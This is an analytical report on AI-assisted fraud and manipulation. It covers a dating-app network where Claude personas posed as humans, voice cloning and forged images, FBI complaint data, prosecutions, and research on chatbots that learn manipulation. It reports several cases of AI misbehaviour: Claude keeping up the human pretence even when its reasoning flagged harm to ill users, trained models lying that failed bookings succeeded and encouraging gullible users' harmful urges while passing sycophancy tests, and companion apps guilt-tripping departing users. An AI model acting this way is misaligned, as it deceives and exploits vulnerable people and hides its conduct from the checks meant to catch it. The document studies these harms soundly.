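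虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the arrangement slightly differently, with AI keeping the relationship going for days and a person stepping in at the critical moment to prove that the match is real. This only partly fits Anthropic's description, since the workers had their own profiles and the personas were instructed to avoid video calls. But Anthropic also mentions that a worker's reply took priority over any automatic reply from Claude, which suggests Claude could answer for the workers too. If so, Carl might have had a real video call with someone who had written only some of the messages he remembered.

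When no real person was available, the software could supply a pre-recorded "video". It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

### Who directed the personas

The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Anthropic does not describe these stages.

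This is direction by instruction, one of the four degrees of direction. The studio decided what the personas would pretend to be, what they would hide and how the conversation would progress, and it left the wording to Claude. Ruth's fraudster did the same when he gave his chatbot a page of orders and let it write to her for five weeks. The studio ordered Claude to conceal that it was an AI. If the studio had told Claude only to keep users paying, and Claude had come up with the lie about being human, this would be direction by goal.

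The studio's decision to deceive whoever signed up is enough to count as direction, even though nobody there chose Carl. Direction by instruction normally includes deciding whom to approach, whereas Carl found the app and swiped on the profiles himself. But a shopkeeper with a rigged scale also decides to cheat his customers without choosing who comes in. This leaves open whether the studio was after vulnerable people in particular.

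The objection that Claude had no orders to take money is harder to answer. Anthropic says the charging was not visible from inside any exchange, so the personas were apparently only keeping up a romance while the app sold the coins. But the same studio wrote the instructions and built the payment system, and a persona that kept Carl writing also kept him using up his allowance. People who divide a plan among several tools are still directing all of them, even if no single tool contains the whole plan.

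The list of users who suspected they were chatting with AI is the best evidence that the studio knew it was deceiving its customers. If the studio had thought customers already knew, it would have had no reason to record which of them had begun to guess. The gig workers may have known much less. Anthropic does not say whether they knew that most of the other profiles were fake.

The workers' own messages are a case of message-by-message direction, because a person chose each one before it went out. An earlier case also fits this description. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot, found through an independent researcher's lead, that its operators marketed for romance scams. The bot gave customers access to several AI models, with Claude advertised as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies. It could also improve profile pictures and offer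 replies for different stages of a scam. When one customer asked it to compliment a potential victim, the bot wrote the compliment and the customer could choose whether to send it.

The published user counts don't establish Anthropic's claim that the dating network, which it calls a cousin of this bot, operated on a much larger scale. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but these were its customers, presumably mostly scammers, whereas the 25,000 people on the dating apps were targets. If each of the bot's customers wrote to just three people, they reached 30,000. The clearer difference is in labour, since the bot's customers had to conduct their own frauds, while the studio could leave thousands of conversations running unattended.

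### Why no single conversation revealed the fraud

Two apps could send Claude the same instructions while telling their customers different things. One says on its opening screen that every character is an AI. Its customers are paying for romantic fiction, and they want a character who never breaks the illusion and always has a reason not to call. The other app says that every profile belongs to a real person. Claude doesn't see what either app tells its customers, which is the only difference between them.

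According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. Most of the other signs of fraud were also outside the chats. The invented likes came from the studio's servers, and the coins were sold in the app. One persona's chat also would not have shown that thousands of others were working under the same rules.

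Anthropic's claim may be slightly too strong. If a user sincerely asks whether he is talking to a machine and the persona denies it, that is deception. But a customer of the fiction app might ask the same question as part of the story. A denial would therefore be a good reason to look at the account more closely, but it would not be proof by itself.

Investigators had to combine the conversations with information about the business. They could do this partly because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and Anthropic's account cites the developers' documentation. Anthropic probably learned about the invented likes and the list of suspicious users this way, though it does not say so. If the studio had written its software without Claude, Anthropic might have seen little more than a very large number of flirtatious role-plays.

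The other AI companies whose models the studio used were in that position or a worse one. A provider whose model only edited portraits or suggested short replies would have had even less reason to suspect fraud. Provider records therefore become less revealing as a customer spreads its work across more companies' models. Anthropic says it has shared its findings with the other providers.

### Users who disclosed illness or distress

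Anthropic examined a sample of the exchanges, and Claude replied in persona in effectively all of them. In a small number, Claude's reasoning before the reply identified the harm, but Claude still replied in persona. In some of these exchanges, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

So at least some of the people the studio deceived were vulnerable in the narrow sense. This is better evidence than the compounds' advertisements to golfers, because it concerns what particular users said about themselves. It is less clear whether the studio exploited that vulnerability, and Anthropic has not published the exchanges. Suppose a woman writes that her scan results were bad. If the persona says it is sorry and asks how she is sleeping, it deceives her into thinking a real person sympathizes with her. If it begs her to come back and talk after every appointment, it also uses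 her illness to keep her on a paid app. Anthropic's description would cover either reply.

Anthropic also reports no instruction about ill or distressed users. The studio directed the deception of everyone on its apps, including these users, but there is no evidence that it sought them out or told the personas to take advantage of what they disclosed. The case would be different if someone at the studio had read such conversations, seen that they kept people paying, and left the instructions unchanged. The studio evidently had some way of detecting suspicion in its users, but Anthropic does not say whether the studio also looked for distress.

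The number of such users is also impossible to estimate, because Anthropic does not say how large its sample was or how it chose the users in it. If the sample was random, four cases among 200 users would suggest about 500 among the 25,000, while four among 20,000 would suggest five.

Loneliness is the vulnerability we would most expect among dating app users. Huxiu's commentary argues that someone who makes a lonely person believe in a human companion, and then uses that trust to keep them paying, exploits an emotional need as well as a lack of information. This seems right for users who were lonely, and invented likes and visitors would be an effective way to influence them. But people can want a partner without being lonely, and plenty of dating app users have full lives and many friends. Using the app is therefore only weak evidence of vulnerability, just as being over seventy is.

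Lonely users may have been more important to the studio than their numbers suggest. The payment system charged for conversation, so the people who talked most would tend to pay most, and lonely people may well have talked most. Testing this would require figures for each user, and Anthropic gives only totals. The average would be 94 messages whether everyone had about 94 or 2,500 people had 850 each and the other 22,500 had ten.

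Some news coverage suggests more about the victims than the evidence supports. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a report from a Utah broadcaster, sets Anthropic's figures beside FBI data on romance scams, which show that losses rose 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion and that Americans over 60 lost more than half of that. The FBI data cover romance scams in general, and nothing connects them to the users of these apps. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, compares the apps to a scam in which fake female personas get men to pay for constant chat, but it also notes that Anthropic gives neither the age nor the sex of the users.

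### What Anthropic's records leave out

Provider records are strong evidence of what the studio asked Claude to do and what Claude wrote in reply. Anthropic also had little to gain by inventing the exchanges with ill users, which reflect badly on its own model. But a provider sees only what reaches its systems, and it decides how much of that to publish. Anthropic's account of GTG-15001 does not include:

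- what users paid, how many of them paid anything, or what the studio earned
- the users' ages and sex
- the studio's name, or whether any user went to the police
- how long the apps had been running before the two weeks in April
- the conversations themselves, or a way for outside researchers to examine them

The most important gap in the evidence is the lack of payment data. The studio sold coins for conversations with people who did not exist, so it almost certainly gained, and the users who paid did not get what the advertising had promised. But we don't know whether a typical paying user lost $5 or $5,000, and some of the 25,000 users may have left after a few free messages without paying anything.

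The case is also weak evidence of how common such apps are. Anthropic says that it chose the cases in its report as the most notable and novel, and that they "aren't typical misuse". As 虎嗅网 points out, we can't infer from them that other dating or companion apps work the same way.

The evidence on GTG-15001 comes from essentially one source, Anthropic, whereas former workers and account records gave separate views of the compounds' trade. 凤凰网 stressed in September that no independent party had verified the findings. CNA's October follow-up, *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), repeats Anthropic's figure that three in four profiles were AI. Searches found no lawsuit, prosecution or reply from the studio. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a reporter or victim would first have to identify the studio.

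Outsiders can check part of the account because Anthropic published some of the apps' names, including DORA, ROMI and KIRA, and several of the studio's web addresses. They can use these to look for the apps and for what the studio promised its users. Anthropic gave further details to Apple and Google, which may be able to see what people paid through their stores.

The conversations are much harder to access. In a pilot project, Anthropic ran analyses designed by researchers at Stanford and Oxford, each on about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. That period may overlap with the two weeks when the personas were under observation. But the pilot excluded conversations from customers who connect their own software to Claude, as the dating apps did, so it is very unlikely to have included these chats.

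Investigators without access to provider records can sometimes learn what those records leave out. A separate network of 26 dating-themed websites came to light in March 2026 through the pictures and videos that drew people to it. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (le Roux, 2026), written for the network-analysis company Graphika, reports that the network's operators used AI to generate or enhance images of invented dating candidates and posted them on social media. Some of the sites are specifically for seniors, which shows that the operators chose to target older people. Outside investigators can't see whether a person or a model answers the seniors who sign up, or on whose instructions.

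## Cloned voices and forged images: complaints and prosecutions

AI companies' records show what a customer asked a model to do, but seldom what happened to the person targeted. Victims can describe the harm in a complaint, but they usually can't tell how AI was used. A woman who pays $9,000 after a call that sounds like her grandson knows what she lost and what frightened her, but not what produced the voice. A criminal case can provide both kinds of evidence, because investigators can search the caller's computer and ask the victim to testify.

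### How a voice or a face is copied

A voice-cloning program starts from a model trained on recordings of many speakers. The model learns to represent what a person says separately from how that person sounds. Given a short sample of a new speaker, it computes numbers that describe the voice, then uses them to speak any typed sentence in that voice. VALL-E, a system that Microsoft researchers described in January 2023, needed a three-second sample, which is shorter than most voicemail greetings.

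Typing works well for a clip prepared in advance but is awkward in conversation, because the victim has to wait while the caller types each answer. Voice conversion avoids this delay by changing the sound of the caller's voice as he talks, while keeping his words and timing. On video, face-swapping software tracks the position and expression of the caller's face and draws somebody else's face in the same pose. To forge a nude picture, an image generator keeps the face from an ordinary photograph and generates the body.

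In a typical call to a relative, the cloned voice of a young man sobs that he has been in an accident, and then a "lawyer" takes the phone and explains how to pay the bail. The frightened relative may hear only a sentence or two of the clone, and the crying and the bad line hide its flaws. Callers who target employees rely on authority instead of fear for a loved one. A fake email from the chief executive announces a confidential deal, and a call in the executive's cloned voice confirms it.

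Blackmailing a teenager with a forged picture works differently, because the blackmailer doesn't have to fool the victim. She knows she never posed for the picture, but the threat still works if she thinks her classmates will believe it's real or pass it around anyway.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans, and has counted those involving AI starting with its 2025 data. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $893 million. That is roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

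| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |
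| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

(Business email compromise is the FBI's term for frauds that trick a company into sending money, including the false chief executive.)

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, its term for family-emergency calls, at just over $5 million. These calls are probably the best-known use of voice cloning. It's unclear whether the figure covers all of them or only those in which the victim mentioned AI. Even if every call used a cloned voice, the losses would be about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

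The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The types listed add up to about 13,500 AI-related complaints and $799 million, so nearly 8,900 complaints appear under no type.

### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported mentions artificial intelligence. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and adjust details such as the crime type and the loss, but the definition doesn't require the criminal to have used AI, or anyone to find the software or test a recording.

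Suppose Dennis loses $40,000 to a website that claims its AI trades currencies for him. The site has no AI and displays invented profits, but his complaint is counted as AI-related because he writes "AI trading platform" in it. Priya loses $40,000 to a man she met online, who had a chatbot write every message he sent her. She doesn't know about the chatbot, so she doesn't mention AI and her complaint isn't counted.

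Dennis's case is realistic. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, warned in January 2024 about frauds that promise large returns from AI trading bots. Some of the $632 million in AI-related investment losses may therefore come from frauds in which AI was only part of the sales pitch. The published totals don't separate these frauds from those in which the fraudster used AI to write messages or to fake a celebrity's endorsement.

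Priya's case is also realistic, and probably much more common. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. I expect that's true, but the comparison can't show it, because the gap would be the same if the remaining frauds had used no AI.

 

Insiders' testimony is better evidence. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to Southeast Asian syndicates like those Gressel and colleagues studied. All 34 insiders they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily, but only 6% of investment fraud complaints mention AI. Unless those insiders were very unusual, many victims read AI-assisted messages without knowing it.

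Victims can also wrongly suspect AI. People who have heard about voice cloning can use it to explain a convincing call, and this may be less embarrassing than admitting they fell for the old trick, in which a stranger says "Grandma, it's me" and waits for her to supply a name.

The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for losses to AI-assisted crime. For written messages, missed cases of AI use very likely outnumber false reports of it. For cloned voices, the count could be too high or too low. There is also no earlier year to compare the count with, so it can't show growth.

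### Why $7.7 billion is not a figure for AI

People over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion to online crime of all kinds in 2025, from fake technical support to lottery fraud. Of this, $352 million, or 4.5%, was AI-related, a figure that AARP, an American organisation for older people, also gives. The $7.7 billion includes some companies' losses, because the FBI counts a business email fraud under this age group when the person reporting it for the business is over 60.

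Older people's losses rose by 59% in a year, or about $2.9 billion. AI-related losses would account for only about 12% of that rise even if all of them were new. Unrecognised AI use could make that share higher, but the complaints can't show how much higher.

The figures also provide little evidence that AI-related crime especially affects people over 60. They account for 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, and they mention AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.2% for all complainants. When they mention it, their average loss is about $112,000, nearly three times their overall average. Much of that difference may come from investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI.

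### A family-emergency call with no recording

In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which a man claimed to have kidnapped her fifteen-year-old daughter. She heard sobbing and was sure it was her daughter's voice, but her daughter was safe. It is unclear how much her certainty should count as evidence that the voice was cloned.

In an invented case where less is known, Helen, who is 79, gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson Tom. He says he has hit a pregnant woman with his car, and someone claiming to be a lawyer then asks for $9,000 in cash. Helen hands it to a courier. That evening she reaches Tom, who has been at work all day. She tells the police that somebody cloned his voice, but nobody recorded the call.

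Helen's certainty is some evidence, but frightened people also recognised voices that belonged to actors long before cloning existed. Suppose a quarter of these calls use a clone, that 80% of the people who hear a clone are sure of the voice, and that 40% of those who hear an actor are equally sure. Out of 100 calls, 25 use a clone and convince 20 people, while 75 use an actor and convince 30. Only 20 of the 50 convinced people heard a clone. Helen's certainty has raised the probability from 25% to 40%, which is well short of proof. (These percentages are made up, and nobody has good figures for the real ones.)

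Other details could change the estimate. Cloning Tom's voice would have been easy if he has posted hours of video, but is much less likely if no recording of him is public. It also matters who first said his name, because if Helen asked "Tom, is that you?", the caller didn't need to know anything about him.

A recording would help, but it might not settle whether the voice was cloned. Ordinary phone lines drop the higher frequencies and compress the rest, which can remove the traces that detection software looks for. An analyst should also check whether the caller had played part of a real video, since the voice would then be Tom's own. A faked video call may have visible signs. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the sound of a cough or sneeze didn't match the picture.

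The best evidence would come from the caller's side. Investigators could look for Tom's voice sample on a seized laptop, or ask a voice-cloning company for its account records. If those records showed that someone uploaded a clip of Tom at 10:30 and typed the words about the accident at 10:40, and phone records showed the call to Helen at 10:45, there would be little doubt that the caller used a cloned voice. The company's records would also identify the account used, which a recording of the call can't do.

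In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Investigators had recordings of the calls. A magician from New Orleans said he had made the audio with a commercial cloning tool, and the political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning it.

Helen's case has no similar evidence. It still proves that someone defrauded a frightened woman, but it lacks one of the four things an accuser has to show, which is that the fraudster used AI.

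### The New York indictment

The largest recent prosecution over imitated voices concerns alleged fraud against companies. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, alleging that they and others stole more than $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom had arrested the three men between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. No court has tested the allegations.

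According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that it targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The conspirators then mimicked the executive's voice, and sometimes his image, in a phone or video call. The fake executive referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a large international firm, who gave payment instructions. The money then went through accounts in several countries and into cryptocurrency.

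The Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which announces the case, uses "super intelligence" as the department's new term for AI. The term normally means a system far more capable than any human, but here it doesn't indicate how advanced the tools were. Goudsward (2026) reports in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that a memo of 6 October told staff to make the substitution in most circumstances, following an order from President Trump.

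The department gives no other details of them. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a close reading of the release, found no product names and no explanation of how the imitation worked. It also added up the losses of the six victims described in the release, who include two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. The sum is about $31.9 million, so three-quarters of the alleged total has no published breakdown.

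One of the few physical objects in the case is a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Prosecutors say Soall, who mainly played British lawyers, used it to sound like a real one, and that it included lines to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that the men also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. But an employee who had never met the lawyer could not have compared the voice with the real one. If AI made a difference, it was probably in the first call, because the employee might have known the chief executive's voice.

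Even convictions on all seven counts might not establish that anyone used AI. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money by deception, an intent to defraud, and the use of electronic communications across state or national borders. Aggravated identity theft requires knowingly using another person's identity during certain other crimes, and using a name can be enough. A jury could find all of this proved even if Soall and his associates had impersonated people without AI. Evidence about the software would have to come out at trial or in a detailed guilty plea.

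Nothing alleged so far suggests that the conspirators chose employees for a vulnerability such as debt or insecure work. But the case does give a reason to distrust the complaint counts. The alleged conspiracy took in $129 million over 20 months, or about $77 million a year if spread evenly. That is more than twice the FBI's figure of $30 million for all AI-related business email fraud in 2025. Some of the victims were abroad and may never have complained to the FBI, and others may have complained without mentioning AI.

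### What arrests and verdicts establish

A defendant can also be acquitted when the use of AI is well established. In the New Hampshire case, nobody seriously disputed that the voice was synthetic, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. A count of convictions would therefore leave out one of the best-proven voice clones on record.

Arrests are weaker evidence than verdicts. In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over a romance fraud that they said had taken about $46 million from men across Asia. Police said the ring's members used face-swapping in video calls to appear as attractive women. This fits what insiders said about the scam compounds, but the announcement gives only the police's side.

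In October 2024, a court in Bolton, England, sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for making child abuse images and for other offences. He had used software with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold online. The case establishes AI use, vulnerable victims and gain. However, Nelson did not use the images to pressure the children, so this part of his crime was not directed use.

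### Forged images and the blackmail of minors

The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sexual blackmail in 2025. In the pattern it describes as most common, a teenager sends an intimate picture to someone she believes is her own age, who then threatens to publish it unless she sends more. A blackmailer can also forge such a picture using only a photograph from a school website or social media account, so a teenager who has never sent anyone an intimate picture can still become a target.

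Complainants aged 17 or younger filed 5,151 extortion complaints with the FBI, and 355 complaints of all kinds that mentioned AI, so at most about 7% of their extortion complaints mentioned it. Victims should be better at spotting a forged picture of themselves than a cloned voice on the phone, because they know whether they ever posed for the picture. But they may not know or mention that AI made it, and the FBI notes that shame and fear often keep victims from reporting.

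Financial losses are a poor measure of this harm, because a teenager with no savings can be terrified and still have no loss for the FBI to record. Complainants under 20 lost an average of about $115 each to sexual blackmail, while those over 60 lost about $2,400.

In September 2023, more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had been sharing fake nude pictures of them, made with an AI app from their social media photographs. One mother said that a boy had asked her daughter for money online and sent her a fake nude of herself when she refused. The following year, a youth court sentenced fifteen schoolchildren to a year's probation for creating child abuse images and for offences against the girls' moral integrity. The sentences establish that the pupils made or spread AI forgeries of real girls, but they leave the alleged blackmail undecided, so the evidence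 for any exploitation is the mother's account.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US child-protection hotline, received about 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it collected to train AI models.

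Companies usually search such data by comparing files with a database of known abuse images. A match is serious, but it shows only that the data contained a known image, not that anyone made the image with AI or used it to threaten a child. The jump from 67,000 to more than a million therefore mostly reflects one company's scanning, and the total can't be used as a count of children blackmailed with forged images.

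## Chatbots that exploit users: designers' orders or a result of training

People committed the frauds described so far deliberately. A chatbot that learned during training to manipulate users may send them the same messages, but that would not be evidence that people use AI to exploit others.

### Manipulation learned from users' approval

The clearest case in which designers did not order the manipulation comes from a laboratory experiment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. Companies have reasons to train on user approval, since thumbs-up ratings are free, paid raters are expensive, and people return to chatbots they like.

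The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Each round had five steps:

1. The model replied to a batch of invented users, whose situations another AI model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers' program kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down".
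4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.
5. The updated model went into the next round.

The researchers continued until the ratings levelled off. In one setting, users told a therapist-like chatbot about urges to gamble, drink or steal, and liked it when the chatbot encouraged those urges. In another, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the urges and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, wondered about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for her lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

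Real people with an addiction often want someone to talk them out of it, so Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into gullible users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and independent users, who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice.

Suppose, for example, that independent users rate good advice 7 and encouragement 2, while gullible users rate good advice 4 and encouragement 9.

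| What the model does | Average rating with 2% gullible users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 4 = 6.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gullible users only | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04 |

Targeting scores only a tenth of a point higher. But the training uses only the highest and lowest ratings, so a few very pleased users can have a disproportionate influence.

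To target gullible users, the model also needs a way to recognise them. At first it had notes on each user's character, which might mention a habit of trusting the chatbot's advice. The researchers then replaced this clue with a favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target users even faster. So a system can single out vulnerable people without any concept of vulnerability, by using a trait that correlates with their ratings and that its developers may never have thought to check.

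In another test the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to judge from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with independent ones. How often the model misjudges users should depend on how common gullible users are. With the invented ratings, encouragement earns a higher rating on average once the chance that a user is gullible passes one half. A slight hint is enough to reach that threshold if half of all users are gullible, but if only 2% are, the clue must be at least 49 times as common among gullible users as among the rest.

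The usual safety checks did not reliably catch or prevent the problem. On public tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth), the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as before training. A company could therefore run tests like these in good faith and find nothing wrong. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips.

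Williams and colleagues created the gullible users on purpose, but they rewarded the model only for high ratings and left it to find out how to get them, so nobody directed the manipulation. It wasn't exploitation, because nobody gained and the users were simulated. The experiment's main weakness is that language models supplied the ratings, and real gullible people may rate replies differently. The researchers answer that a very small minority who rate replies the same way would be enough for a model to learn to manipulate.

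Later evidence from real users supports part of this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of models trained to attract "Love" reactions. A moderately trained version received 9.7% more of them than the original model, and a more heavily trained version received 28% more. The second version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which was an unwanted side effect of the training. But this is almost the opposite of keeping users in conversation, and nothing in the test suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users.

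### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways it had not intended.

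OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and likely to please users. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as better use of memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

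A small change in the weights given to training signals can make flattery score higher than honesty. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering reply does, by 7.2 to 6.8. This can happen without anyone deciding to favour flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

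Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. Automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Despite the testers' concern, OpenAI released the update because users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

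Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four said that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel before the release to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible if the team never formally objected, but they differ on how specific the warning was.

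Even by the employees' account, OpenAI did not direct HH to become sycophantic. It wanted people to like ChatGPT and return to it, which a chatbot can achieve by being useful. The employees say the company trusted its usage figures over its testers, which may have been careless but isn't directed use.

OpenAI's next decision is harder to classify. The company returned to a version from March, known as GG, and kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. So the company knowingly kept a model that flattered people, although less than HH did. OpenAI had also received strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

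Calling this directed exploitation would require evidence that OpenAI knew the flattery was keeping vulnerable people on ChatGPT and left it in place for that reason. The Times reports a different reason for keeping GG. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, said some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her statement is evidence of a general warning, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse, but it doesn't establish what the people who chose GG knew about its users.

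The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of these crises can't be blamed on it. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating default model. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company aims to help users thrive, and tracks whether they return because this shows ChatGPT is useful.

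### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Companion apps sell an ongoing relationship with an AI persona, usually as a friend or partner. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras, so the companies behind them have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

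The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion chatbot, then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
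| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The figure most people quote, 37.4%, is the share for the first five apps. It falls to 31.2% when Flourish, a wellness app, is included. The paper's summary calls the 1,200 messages "real farewells", but no human user was leaving. Long-term users may get different replies.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). A friend might say the same out of politeness, so some readers won't consider it manipulation. Excluding every reply that used this tactic, the rate of manipulation for the five apps would still be about 25%. Other tactics were to claim that the companion existed only for the user, hint at something it still had to say, demand an answer or ignore the goodbye. Some replies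 described the companion physically holding the user back, such as "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\*".

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot the researchers had built. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave or keep chatting. Those who got the neutral reply stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" averaged 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies had smaller effects, with averages of 42 to 63 seconds and roughly 1 to 1.5 messages.

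The paper's "up to 14×" rise in engagement is in the number of messages, and it is that large partly because the neutral group wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

Curiosity explained the extra messages when the chatbot hinted at something unsaid, and anger explained them for all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain them. In a sample of participants who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

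These results are good evidence of manipulation, because people stayed without enjoying it more, but weak evidence about vulnerability. The participants were adults in general, and nearly everyone is curious about an unfinished sentence. The researchers list adolescents and people who depend on a companion for emotional support as subjects for later studies. A lonely user could plausibly find "I exist solely for you" harder to resist, but this experiment can't show that.

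### Ordered, tolerated or unnoticed

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish how the replies arise or whether the apps' designers know how common they are. A designer may have told the model to delay users who are leaving. Training may have produced the behavior, as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. They cite an interview with Replika's chief executive as part of their evidence that companies already retrain chatbots on real users' reactions. The model may also have learned the behavior from clingy characters in fiction.

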